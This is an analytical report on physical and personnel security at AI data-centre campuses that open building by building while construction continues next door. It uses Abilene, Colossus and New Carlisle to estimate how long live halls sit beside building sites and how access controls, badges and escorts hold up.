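# Running AI training beside active construction: security on campuses that open in phases

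## What a phased AI campus is and what needs protecting

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of neighbouring buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and it draws as much electricity as a large city. Operators now commonly open these campuses in phases, running work in the first building while they construct the next one a short distance away. Very valuable computing equipment therefore runs beside an active building site for months, sometimes years, and the operator has to decide who and what may pass between the two.

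### The parts of a campus

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings close together that run specialised AI chips and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The largest in its directory is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and has 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power. IT power is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses; total facility capacity is 20 to 50 percent higher. The next largest is Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW. Stargate Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, is third with 824 MW.

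The computers stand in data halls, large rooms with rows of cabinets called racks. One standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and uses over 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Moving air can't remove that much heat, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and rows of large machines outdoors release the heat to the air. A substation lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the buildings can use. Many sites add their own gas turbines, as well as diesel generators for emergencies. The plans for one of Amazon's data centres for Anthropic include 238 diesel generators.

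To train a large model, engineers split one calculation among many thousands of chips. At each step, the chips compute their shares, exchange results over a fast network and update the model before the next step begins, so a failed machine or broken link can hold up all the others. xAI trained its Grok 4 model on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If an operator connects a campus's buildings in one network, a single training run can span halls that opened at different dates, and its cables may cross ground where crews are still digging.

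### Why operators open in phases

Phased commissioning means testing a campus and bringing it into service one building or hall at a time, before the whole is finished. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), written for the Security Industry Association, a US trade body, describes this as the industry's new norm.

In this report, a live building (or hall) has its chips installed and customers' work running on them. The construction zone is the part of the campus still under a building contractor's control. The boundary separates the two, both on the ground and on the network. It moves at each handover, when the contractor transfers a finished building to the operator. The overlap period runs from the first building going live to the end of construction. Security acceptance is the operator's recorded check that a building's security works, made before sensitive work starts there. A temporary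 measure is a guard post, fence, camera, badge rule or exception that stands in for a permanent control.

The most obvious reason to open a campus before it is complete is financial. Computing equipment is by far the largest expense on a campus, and Epoch AI puts the cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion. Each new generation of chips lowers the value of the last, so processors in a finished hall lose value every week they sit idle while neighbouring halls are built.

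Electricity also arrives in steps. At Abilene, the first 200 MW phase started up in September 2025, but construction of an initial 360 MW of gas turbines finished only in January 2026, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-centre projects. An operator that waited for all the power would have left the first buildings idle for no engineering reason.

Customer demand and competition also push operators to open campuses in phases. AI developers want computing capacity as soon as it exists, and no operator gains by keeping a working building closed until construction ends. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that Amazon completed its first 500 MW at New Carlisle in June 2025 and passed one gigawatt in March 2026, ahead of Abilene.

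### What needs protecting

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why they matter more than most company secrets. Rebuilding a leading model would take the training data, computing power and research behind it, while a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its basic design, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief could also remove the safeguards and pass the model on, and no one could recall the copies.

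The chips in a live building must hold a model's weights to train it or to answer users. Data centres are also becoming more important to guard. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, and expects that over time they will keep them only in data centres.

The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. Size does not protect algorithmic insights, the know-how about training a better model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of these. An electrician who walks past an unattended terminal could therefore learn something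 valuable, though not the weights themselves.

The chips themselves need protection from theft and tampering. They are exposed even before they are switched on, as they pass through loading areas on the way to the racks.

Training runs also need a different kind of protection. A run must continue without interruption and produce the model its developers intended. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, sets integrity and availability as goals alongside confidentiality, and treats the data that goes into a model as something an attacker might poison. RAND's 2024 work covered only the theft of weights. That limit matters beside a construction zone, where a digger cutting a cable or a fault on a shared power feed would stop a run without anything being stolen.

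The building itself is also an asset, and attackers can have reason to target it before any chips arrive. IAPS, a think tank that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, lists tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation among the neglected techniques of capable adversaries. Once the plasterboard is up, inspecting the inside of a wall means taking it down. Thiergart and colleagues list facility construction among the requirements that an owner must plan years ahead. They base their physical requirements on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for building rooms that hold its most sensitive information, which require walls, floor and ceiling to form one continuous barrier. An operator who intends to use a building for sensitive work therefore has reason to guard it during construction.

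### Who could do harm

Most of the people who could damage a live building from a neighbouring construction site mean no harm, but they could still damage it by accident, which takes no motive or skill. Construction next door makes such accidents more likely. Epoch AI reports that about 3,000 workers were on the Abilene site in July 2025, using heavy machinery and working to a schedule. There is no public count of these accidents at AI campuses, so nobody outside the companies can say how often they happen.

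Thieves want things they can sell, such as chips, copper and tools. A building site gives them cover, because lorries, strangers and temporary fencing look normal there. That cover is much less useful to criminals who want the model weights, since they can try to steal those over the internet from another country.

Insiders are people who misuse legitimate access. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk. An employee who already holds a badge for the live building gains little from the construction next door. Technicians and subcontractors who work in both the live building and the construction area are harder cases, and the operator may know them only as names on another firm's list.

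Of those who intend harm, state intelligence agencies gain the most from an adjacent construction site. They have the patience to place someone in a job and wait, and RAND's list of 38 ways to get at model weights includes job placement, physical access and supply-chain tampering. A campus under construction has thousands of short-term jobs with many employers, and Epoch AI concedes that vetting everyone is hard. It also has buildings whose walls are still open. An intelligence service, unlike a thief, might have a use for such a building even if it will hold nothing valuable until next year.

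This ranking is an inference from what each group wants and lacks, because there is no published set of incidents to test it against. Experts also disagree most here. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about digital attacks, but their answers on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence varied widely.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study sorts defences by the attacker they can probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) is enough against amateurs, and SL2 against professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort. SL3 is meant to hold against criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 against most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 against most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of those below it. Physical security requirements include guards and visitor logs at SL2, regular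 sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices at SL3, a ban on devices near the equipment at SL4, and supervised access for everyone at SL5. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide for security teams rather than a complete standard, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible at the time. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, against an adversary with a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars.

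The scheme covers insider threats only from SL3 up. An operator at SL2 may have good locks and a staffed gate but no defense against a dishonest worker whom the guards let in every morning.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. They add that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years, and that private companies lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. More than 100 independent experts helped prepare the report, which reviews existing research and did not involve testing any sites. IAPS also considers the data centres now being built not on track to be secure against advanced state threats, and the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists protecting model weights from top-tier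 adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

Bengio and colleagues also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, but those involved Meta and Mistral models that got out through people the developers had given access to. The lack of a known break-in offers little reassurance, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

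### What is publicly known about security on these sites

Cooling equipment is too big to hide, and satellite images show when land clearing starts and when roofs go on. It is harder to tell from outside when a building starts operating, which is the moment that matters most for security. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) could report in March that four of the buildings had roofs, but not that they were operating. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April, after a post by Oracle implied that only about 200 MW was running, Epoch AI moved its date for 600 MW back by nearly two months. If specialists with good imagery cannot be sure which buildings are operating, they also cannot say where the boundary runs on a given day.

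Much less is public about the inside. Some developers commit publicly to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's SL3, while others have made no public security commitment. *Security* gives only its speaker's personal estimate of the levels AI companies have reached, because the companies do not publish them. There is also no detailed public account of how the operators of Abilene, Colossus or New Carlisle screen construction workers, separate their networks or check a building before loading a model into it. Some of this silence is reasonable, since a published guard plan would help an attacker, and RAND accepts that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share.

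The trade literature fills some of the gap for the industry as a whole. Dunton reports that physical security gets 5 percent or less of the build budget at many data centres, and sometimes under 1 percent at the largest companies. She is a managing partner at a security firm and wrote for an association of security suppliers, so she has an interest in larger budgets. Her paper also names no campus, but its account of live racks beside heavy construction matches the satellite images.

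## How campuses go live building by building

The buildings on an AI campus go through much the same steps whoever owns them. Campuses differ more in how many buildings are at different steps at the same time, and in how long that overlap lasts.

### From empty shell to first customer job

Contractors first build the shell (the foundations, frame, walls and roof). Electricians and pipefitters then install the power and cooling equipment, a stage called fit-out. Lockwood's web notes on the Stargate project list the two stages separately for Abilene's first two buildings. The plan for Building 1, which covers 482,000 square feet, budgeted $292 million for construction from June 2024 to May 2025 and $140 million for fit-out by September 2025. Building 2 is almost the same size and was to start and finish about three months later, with a fit-out budget of $384 million.

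Engineers test the equipment in stages, commonly numbered from one to five, though firms divide them differently. Manufacturers first run the generators, chillers and switchgear at the factory, often while the buyer's engineers watch. When the machines reach the site, inspectors look for damage and compare the installation with the drawings. Technicians then start each machine on its own. After that they test whole systems, for example by cutting the grid supply to see whether the generators take over. On a liquid-cooled site, crews also flush the pipes, because grit could block the narrow channels in the plates that cool the chips.

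The last stage is the integrated systems test, which covers power, cooling and controls together. Engineers can run it before any computers arrive by bringing in load banks, large heaters that draw as much electricity and give off as much heat as the racks will. They then cut the power or stop a pump and see whether the hall keeps running.

Once a hall passes, lorries bring the racks, and technicians connect each one to power, coolant and network cables. The operator runs the chips at heavy load, often for days, so that weak parts fail before a customer depends on them. This burn-in tends to expose loose cables, leaking couplings and faulty processors. Engineers then link the hall's switches to those of the halls already running and measure how quickly chips in different racks exchange data, looking for slow links. The building goes live when customers start work on the new machines, usually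 with short jobs to try them out before committing a long run.

In practice these steps overlap. OpenAI stated that Oracle began delivering the first racks to Abilene in June 2025, while the fit-out of Building 1 was not due to finish until September. Very expensive hardware was therefore probably arriving in a building where contractors still had months of work to do. (With its chips, each building costs about $3.9 billion on Epoch AI's estimate.)

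A building can also open one hall at a time. Southland Industries, a US mechanical contractor, describes a West Texas project where the first building's first data halls were ready after 11 months and the last halls were ready in under 18. On a job like that, the boundary between live halls and construction runs through the building for up to seven months, and the two sides may share a corridor.

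By default, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation, for fit-out, racks and network. Its later records suggest that this is often too short. Building 4 at Abilene had its roof by late September 2025, and Epoch AI dates its opening to late May 2026, about eight months later. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power and others when the computers come online, so two announcements can put the same building's opening weeks apart.

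### Abilene's eight buildings

Crews at Abilene worked on several buildings at different stages. Roofers can move to the next building while pipefitters start on the one just roofed, which keeps each trade busy. On 26 September 2025, about the day Building 1 went live, trucks and construction equipment stood beside Building 2. Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had a roof. Five gas turbines were in place and five more were under construction. The larger of the campus's two substations was unfinished.

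By mid-January 2026, Building 2 looked as finished as Building 1. Building 3 had all its power and cooling equipment but still showed signs of construction. Building 4 had about 80 percent of its chillers, and the other four buildings had few or none. In late March, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2, which suggested that Buildings 3 and 4 were still starting up. By late July, the last four buildings had roofs, and crews were fitting them out.

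Epoch AI's record, last updated on 1 November 2026, gives five opening dates. Each building adds about 103 MW of IT power.

| Period | Live buildings | Days | Live-building days | What the opening date rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Sep – 24 Dec 2025 | 1 | 89 | 89 | Estimate from imagery, close to a company announcement |
| 24 Dec 2025 – 23 May 2026 | 2 | 150 | 300 | Expected completion date in a state filing, consistent with imagery |
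| 23 May – 10 Sep 2026 | 4 | 110 | 440 | Estimate, one month after a company post |
| 10 Sep – 1 Nov 2026 | 6 | 52 | 312 | Company statement that six buildings had been delivered |
| Total | | 401 | 1,141 | End date (Buildings 7 and 8) is an estimate |

Crusoe, the company developing the campus, announced on 30 September 2025 that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was live, but the announcement did not confirm that both were fully running. Epoch AI counted only Building 1, because its satellite image from four days earlier showed Building 2 unfinished. On 9 March 2026, Oracle posted that two buildings were completely operational and the rest of the campus was still under construction (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, 2026).

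The evidence for Buildings 5 and 6 is a remark by Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's co-chief executive, on its earnings call of 10 September 2026 that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to the customer. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use, since Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that at a sister site in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer's delivery date comes earlier, on the day the tenant receives a finished building that is not yet fully operational.

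Oracle gave no opening date for Buildings 7 and 8, so Epoch AI estimated one. It noticed that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025. It estimated that Building 3 opened seven months after that September, and added seven months to March. Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's opening to 23 May, nearly eight months after the September image. With that newer date, the same method puts the opening of Buildings 7 and 8 at about 18 November.

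### Adding up the overlap at Abilene

On Epoch AI's dates the overlap period at Abilene lasted 401 days, from 26 September 2025 to 1 November 2026. One building was live at the start of that time and six at the end, so its length alone says little about how much there was to protect. A better measure is the live-building day, which is one live building standing beside construction for one day. Two live buildings over 150 days make 300 of them. The four periods add up as follows:

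89 × 1 + 150 × 2 + 110 × 4 + 52 × 6 = 1,141 live-building days

Dividing by 401 gives an average of 2.8 live buildings beside the construction zone.

The total number of live-building days depends heavily on the estimated opening dates, and errors near the end matter most because more buildings are live by then. If Buildings 7 and 8 opened on 18 November, the overlap would grow by 17 days to 418, and the total by 102 to 1,243. Epoch AI's report of 17 April 2026 counted Buildings 3 and 4 as operational. Using that date instead of 23 May would add 72 live-building days, but the earlier date is unlikely because Oracle reported only 200 MW in operation five days later. Buildings 5 and 6 might also have opened before Oracle mentioned them. If they opened on 28 July, when Epoch AI last recorded them as unconfirmed, the total would rise by 88.

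The start date could be wrong too, because Epoch AI dates a building from when it is fully operational, and customers may well have used the first racks earlier. The end date assumes that construction stops when the last building opens, but crews usually stay on to fix defects, and Microsoft has taken a site next door. The 401-day figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### How many people were building it

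Published workforce figures for Abilene measure different things. Epoch AI reports about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, before any building was fully live. Press reports from a tour for politicians and journalists that September gave more than 6,000 construction workers a day. The September figure is the most useful for security because it is a daily headcount from the week Building 1 went live.

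The 9,000 figure comes from Oracle representatives, who said the project created 9,000 immediate construction jobs, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*. A company promoting a project has reason to make its job count as large as possible, and the figure does not mean that 9,000 people were on site on any one day. Oracle expects about 1,000 long-term jobs on the finished campus, so in September 2025 there were about six builders on site for every permanent worker expected.

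These figures don't include the number of different people who have worked on the campus since 2024, which a security team would want most because each of those people has seen part of the layout. That number is probably higher than the daily count, because roofers and concrete crews leave when their work is done and other trades replace them.

Contractors can reduce the number of workers on site by building parts elsewhere. Southland Industries says that making modules off site while work continues on site reduces labour and limits risk on the campus. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells that kind of construction, but installing a pipe rack that arrives complete does take fewer people beside a live hall.

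### Colossus 1 and 2

xAI, now part of SpaceX, converted existing buildings in Memphis instead of starting on open ground. Colossus 1 is a former Electrolux factory. By the company's own account it took 122 days to build, and the company then doubled it to 200,000 graphics processors in another 92 days, as Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, an investor commentary, relays. If the first half kept running during the expansion, live machines and installation crews shared a site, and probably a building, for those 92 days. Colossus 1 now has about 230,000 processors and draws more than 300 MW, and Heffernan reports that Anthropic rents all of it.

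Colossus 2 began with a million-square-foot warehouse that xAI bought in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Sources give three different months for its opening. Bisnow, citing the analysts SemiAnalysis, reported 200 MW running six months after the purchase. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the first cluster, of about 110,000 processors, at around 19 October 2025, because the gas turbines meant to power it were not yet fully connected in September. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, gives January 2026. Epoch AI's date has the most evidence, since the imagery fits the processor count in the company's S-1, the document filed before selling shares to the public.

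Construction at Colossus 2 continued beside Building 1 after it opened. In January 2026, three months after the first cluster started, crews had almost finished a large array of fans next to the building and had begun two more. By April the first array was working, a second cluster of 110,000 processors had started, and another array was half built. Work had also begun on cooling for Building 2. The roof of Building 3 was half complete in June, when Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 946 MW. Counting live buildings would understate the overlap between construction and operation, because crews were working right outside a building that was already running.

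A frontier model was also in training there during construction. According to the S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 in May 2026, and SpaceX had agreed that month to rent capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic. Crews were putting up a third building in the same months. It is unclear from the passage which halls the training run used or how far they were from the construction.

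Epoch AI now estimates Colossus 2's power capacity at 1,246 MW. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed 946 MW in early November, so the estimate rose by 300 MW within weeks. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which means Colossus 2's capacity is probably between about 890 and 1,740 MW. The Abilene figure is more certain because it matches numbers from Crusoe and Oracle.

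SpaceX reports larger totals, but they cover its whole fleet. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives 1.7 GW as of 30 September, with a target of 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year. These are nameplate figures, which multiply the number of installed processors by the power each one draws. Skidmore cautions that it is unclear how much of the company's capacity is operational and how much is installed but not yet powered. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* says that power at xAI's sites lags behind the computers. A hall at Colossus can therefore hold racks well before anyone counts it as live.

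Epoch AI projected in August that Building 3 would be complete on 25 February 2027, which would make the overlap 494 days, counting from October 2025. The November jump in power suggests that SpaceX may finish sooner, but the company keeps adding sites. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* lists two across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. One is a former Spam warehouse that SpaceX expected to open in December. The other is a former training ground for police and firefighters, where two new buildings were due by the end of November.

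Public reports on the Memphis workforce describe working patterns but give no headcount. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has said that crews work around the clock, seven days a week, and that people from cafés and shops learn the simpler tasks within days, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh (*SpaceX dùng nhóm ArmyX đào tạo nhân viên pha chế, bán lẻ*). SpaceX has offered its own employees a 20 percent premium to spend six weeks at Memphis or Southaven, according to EconoTimes. Short assignments and quick training bring many new people to a site, and if Musk's description is right, the site is no quieter at night than during the day.

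### New Carlisle

Amazon's New Carlisle campus, part of its Project Rainier programme, has many smaller buildings and opens them in blocks. Seven were live by 23 June 2025, each with about 57 MW of IT power, a little over half as much as a building at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates four more to 23 December, five more to 23 March 2026, and Buildings 17 and 18 to 19 October. All of these are estimates, mostly based on how long the roofs had been finished. The head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running, which fits the first seven buildings.

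Amazon's campus became "fully operational" in the same month, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025), which also reported that seven of 30 planned buildings were running. More than three-quarters of the buildings had yet to open, so the phrase did not mean that construction was over.

Epoch AI expects Buildings 19 to 32, on cleared land just south of the existing rows, to open around 17 March 2028. It saw foundations there in May 2026 and added 22 months, the time earlier buildings took from that stage. However, its 3 June entry describes the same ground as bare, with no foundations visible. If the June entry is right, the buildings will probably open later than March 2028.

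### How long the overlaps last

| Campus | First building live | Last building live | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first expansion | 2024 | After doubling | About 92 days |
| Abilene | 26 Sep 2025 | 1 Nov 2026 (estimate) | 401 days |
| New Carlisle, Buildings 1–18 | 23 Jun 2025 | 19 Oct 2026 (estimate) | 483 days |
| Colossus 2, to Building 3 | 19 Oct 2025 | 25 Feb 2027 (projection) | 494 days |
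| New Carlisle, all 32 buildings | 23 Jun 2025 | 17 Mar 2028 (projection) | 998 days |

Every overlap in the table lasts more than a year except the one for the expansion of Colossus 1, and New Carlisle's lasts nearly three. The amount of live capacity beside construction also varied widely. Over the 483 days to October 2026, New Carlisle averaged 11.7 live buildings and Abilene 2.8. New Carlisle's buildings are smaller, so IT power is a fairer comparison. By that measure, New Carlisle averaged about 660 MW live beside construction and Abilene about 290 MW. Crews working on a separate field south of the live rows are also easier to keep out than crews bolting fans together beside a running hall, as at Colossus 2, but the table's day counts don't reflect this difference.

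Plans also tend to understate how long construction and operation overlap. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025), Epoch AI forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of total facility power in July 2026. At the end of that month only four buildings were live, with perhaps 580 MW including cooling. Epoch AI's current dates show the campus passing 1 GW in November, when Buildings 7 and 8 opened. A security manager who had hired guards and rented fencing based on the original forecast would have needed both for about four more months.

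## Keeping construction crews out of live buildings

Only a few of the thousands of people who arrive each day to build a phased campus ever need to enter a live building. The operator has to keep the others out without slowing construction.

Dunton reports that where live racks sit beside heavy construction, security installers have days instead of weeks to bring each new area into use. She recommends access control by zone, temporary camera coverage, clear marking of where the live area ends, and plans for responding quickly to incidents. The first two would bring business to the equipment sellers whose trade body published her paper. She lists all four in a single sentence and reports no test of any of them.

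Public records on actual campuses contain little about these controls. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a guard house of about 300 square feet as part of the work on Abilene's Building 7. *Inside Stargate AI's massive Texas data center campus* (2025) mentions a makeshift six-lane road for roughly 6,400 workers, who shared the site with lorries. Neither gives the rules that guards apply. Details of how each control works therefore have to come from ordinary building-site practice and from places that publish their entry rules, such as US government laboratories.

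### Gates, roads and badges

The gate is the first barrier a worker reaches. If builders and the operator's staff have separate gates and roads, a driver delivering steel has no reason to pass the live building's door. This prevents honest mistakes, such as a delivery to the wrong building, and makes a builder on the staff road easy to notice. It does little to stop someone who deliberately walks across open ground to the live building.

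Temporary roads are the weak point. The road that builders use in March may be inside the live area by May, and drivers who come once a month will follow the old route. Closing one gate also pushes everyone towards the other. *Protesters block entrance to xAI's Memphis data center* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that environmental protesters blocked the entrance to Colossus 1 on 1 May 2026. It does not mention anyone getting in. But if a blockade sent concrete lorries to a second gate, the guard there would be under pressure to let them through before their loads set.

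A badge links a named person to a list of doors and an end date. If it opens only one building and expires when the job ends, a roofer on Building 6 can't open Building 2, and a lost badge is of little use to whoever finds it. Fermilab's *Site access* describes a simple version at a US physics laboratory. A taxi driver without the required identity document gets a dashboard pass that opens no buildings and must return it when leaving by the same gate. Vetting, the employer's background check before issuing a badge, can reveal a criminal record, but a recruit whom an intelligence service chose for a clean past will pass it.

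Badges limited to one hall go out of date quickly when crews move between halls. ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job* describes crews "hopscotching" at Abilene, where the crew that finishes data hall A goes to hall C while the crew from B goes to D. The main contractor, DPR, manages 60 subcontractors, and the other lead contractors have another 30, so requests for badge changes come from about 90 firms. Oracle says that some 8,000 people have worked on the first Abilene campus (Chow 2026, *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, *Time*). If each of them changed zone only twice, the badge office would have had 16,000 changes to make. It is easier to give everyone access to the whole site, but then the badges no longer keep crews out of live buildings, even though they look the same.

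### Fences and doors

A fence is useful mostly because people don't cross it by accident, so guards have reason to question anyone on the wrong side. A fit person can climb temporary fencing in well under a minute. Against a deliberate intruder, it only gives someone time to respond, and only if a guard or camera is watching. Inside a building, the boundary may be a plywood wall or a line of tape, and tape stops only people who are willing to obey it.

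On a changing site, crews take out a fence panel to get a machine through and leave the gap open into the night shift. They stack pallets against the fence, which makes it easy to climb. Cameras end up pointing at where the boundary was last month. Dunton reports that designers specify cameras 18 feet up and expect them to recognise faces, or set number-plate cameras at angles from which they cannot read a plate. If permanent systems have these faults, trailer-mounted cameras that are moved every few weeks probably do too. She also finds that the construction contract usually covers fences and gates while the security team handles cameras and badge readers, so builders can move a fence without the security team knowing.

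The strongest barrier is at the live building. An interlocking entrance has two doors with a small space between them, and the second stays shut until the first has closed. This stops tailgating, where someone slips in behind a person with a valid badge. Thiergart and colleagues call for these entrances at every way in and out of the most sensitive areas, with more than one proof of identity and sensors that detect a second person. Ordinary commercial sites already have something similar. Scripps News' *Inside the secretive data centers powering the AI boom* describes a single-file turnstile, several card swipes and a biometric scan at a Digital Realty data centre in Dallas, where touching a cage around the servers sets off an alarm throughout the building.

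An interlock protects only the doorway it stands in. A new building also has loading docks, roof hatches and holes in the wall where pipes will go, and its fire exits must open from the inside. Racks are too big for a one-person booth, so installers need a large door open for hours while they arrive. ENR reports that DPR's own crews fitted the doors, frames and door hardware at Abilene, so the firm knows how the doors that will later keep its workers out were put together.

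### Escorts, tool checks and the last day

Past the door, a visitor without clearance needs an escort, a trusted person who stays close and watches. A good escort stops people from wandering, taking photographs or plugging in a device unseen, but many escorts can't tell whether an electrician is tightening a connection or loosening it. Escorting also fails for ordinary reasons, such as when one of the crew goes to fetch a part or a half-hour job runs into the night. When the layout changes weekly, a job that began in the construction zone on Monday can be inside the live area by Thursday, before anyone has booked an escort.

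Tool and vehicle checks are meant to catch radios and recording devices going in and processors and spools of copper coming out. Sandia National Laboratories' *Entry Points* describes strict checks at a site run by a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Everyone gets out of the vehicle and walks through a metal detector, guards scan all equipment, and the driver opens every compartment. Sandia warns visitors that this slows entry.

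Screening every worker at the main gate of an AI campus would be hard. If 6,400 people arrived within two hours and each check took one minute, the operator would need more than 50 lanes. Steel-toed boots and full tool belts would also keep setting off the metal detectors. It makes more sense to search people at the line around the live buildings, where far fewer cross, and to count tools in and out against a list. But that line moves as buildings open, so a toolbox already in a store cupboard when a building goes live ends up inside the line without ever having been checked.

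The last control is cancelling workers' access when their job ends, so that they can't return with a card that still opens doors. The person who knows the job has ended is usually a subcontractor's foreman, who gains nothing by telling the badge office. If badges expire every Friday unless the foreman renews them, a forgotten renewal locks a worker out instead of leaving a former worker with access. Weekly expiry causes queues on Monday morning, and someone will eventually propose monthly renewal instead. The access list also needs clearing when a building is handed over, because construction workers lose their right to enter it even if their jobs continue.

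### People who have to cross

Some people have legitimate work on both sides of the line, and a rule that simply keeps builders out does not help with them.

Commissioning engineers may need to stand in the live building while they test the next one, to check that the test does not disturb equipment there. There are few of them and they work to a schedule, so an operator can give them named badges for both zones and book each visit. Controlling what they carry is harder. A laptop that an engineer has connected to unfinished equipment should not be taken into the live building.

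Electricians finishing snag lists cross between the construction zone and live buildings more often. A snag list is the set of small defects left when a building is nominally complete, such as a loose cover or a mislabelled breaker. Clearing it takes many short visits that are hard to predict far ahead, and the same electricians usually spend the rest of the week in the construction zone. An operator can save the jobs for one escorted session a week, or keep a small crew that does only snags and never goes back to the construction zone. The cheapest measure is to finish the list before the chips arrive, but that requires good work the first time. One Abilene electrician told Chow that managers expected lower quality there than at other sites he had worked on. He spoke anonymously, and Oracle and its contractors dispute the broader complaints about safety, but poorer work would mean longer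 lists and more crossings.

Technicians from the chip vendors are even harder to supervise, because they open the machines that hold the model weights and an escort is unlikely to understand what they are doing. They also come when something breaks, which can happen at any hour. An operator can pair each technician with one of its own hardware engineers and keep on site any failed parts that store data. It can also use the same few technicians each time, so that guards know to question anyone they don't recognize.

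Emergency crews can't wait for access checks. Chow found 14 emergency calls from the first Abilene site between December 2024 and mid-2026, for problems that included heat illness and a foot under a machine. Police also responded to a death there on 1 October 2025, five days after Building 1 opened, according to Epoch AI's dates. They suspected a medical event and saw no sign of foul play. Oracle's *Facts about construction safety in Abilene* (2026) says that the site has medical trailers and that the company encourages emergency calls for anyone who may need more care than the trailers can provide. On-site treatment reduces the number of ambulances that enter the site but can't eliminate the need for them.

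For emergencies, Dunton recommends agreeing access routines with the emergency services in advance, checking that radios work together, and rehearsing. The sensible routine is to open the gate, send a guard with the vehicle, and write the record afterwards. An emergency crew with an old map may still arrive where a fence has replaced the gate. An intruder could also raise a false alarm to get doors opened. After a full evacuation, the operator should search the live building and check everyone who comes back in before treating it as secure again. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce a related caution from the US government's catalogue of security controls, that an organisation requiring two people to approve an action should consider what happens when safety demands an immediate response.

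### Whether escorting works for thousands of people

Thiergart and colleagues' draft has the strictest published rules on who may enter an AI facility alone. It divides a facility into Red Zones, where the most sensitive information may be processed or stored, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. On a phased campus, the live buildings would be Red and the construction zone Black, as long as no cable joined them.

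Only people in the highest of five clearance tiers may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and the operator's own staff in the fourth tier, needs a continuous escort from the top tier, with a log of all activity. The draft also bans wireless devices in Red Zones, so a visiting electrician would have to leave their phone outside.

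The draft gives no ratio of escorts to visitors, so testing whether the rule scales requires assumptions. Suppose 6,400 builders work on the campus each day, those who cross do so in crews of four, and each crew needs two cleared escorts. Suppose also that builders work 60 hours a week, which a union electrician told Chow is now common on data-centre jobs, and that escorts work 40.

| Share of builders who cross | People crossing | Crews | Escorts on duty | Escorts employed |
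|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 5% | 320 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| 100% | 6,400 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 4,800 |

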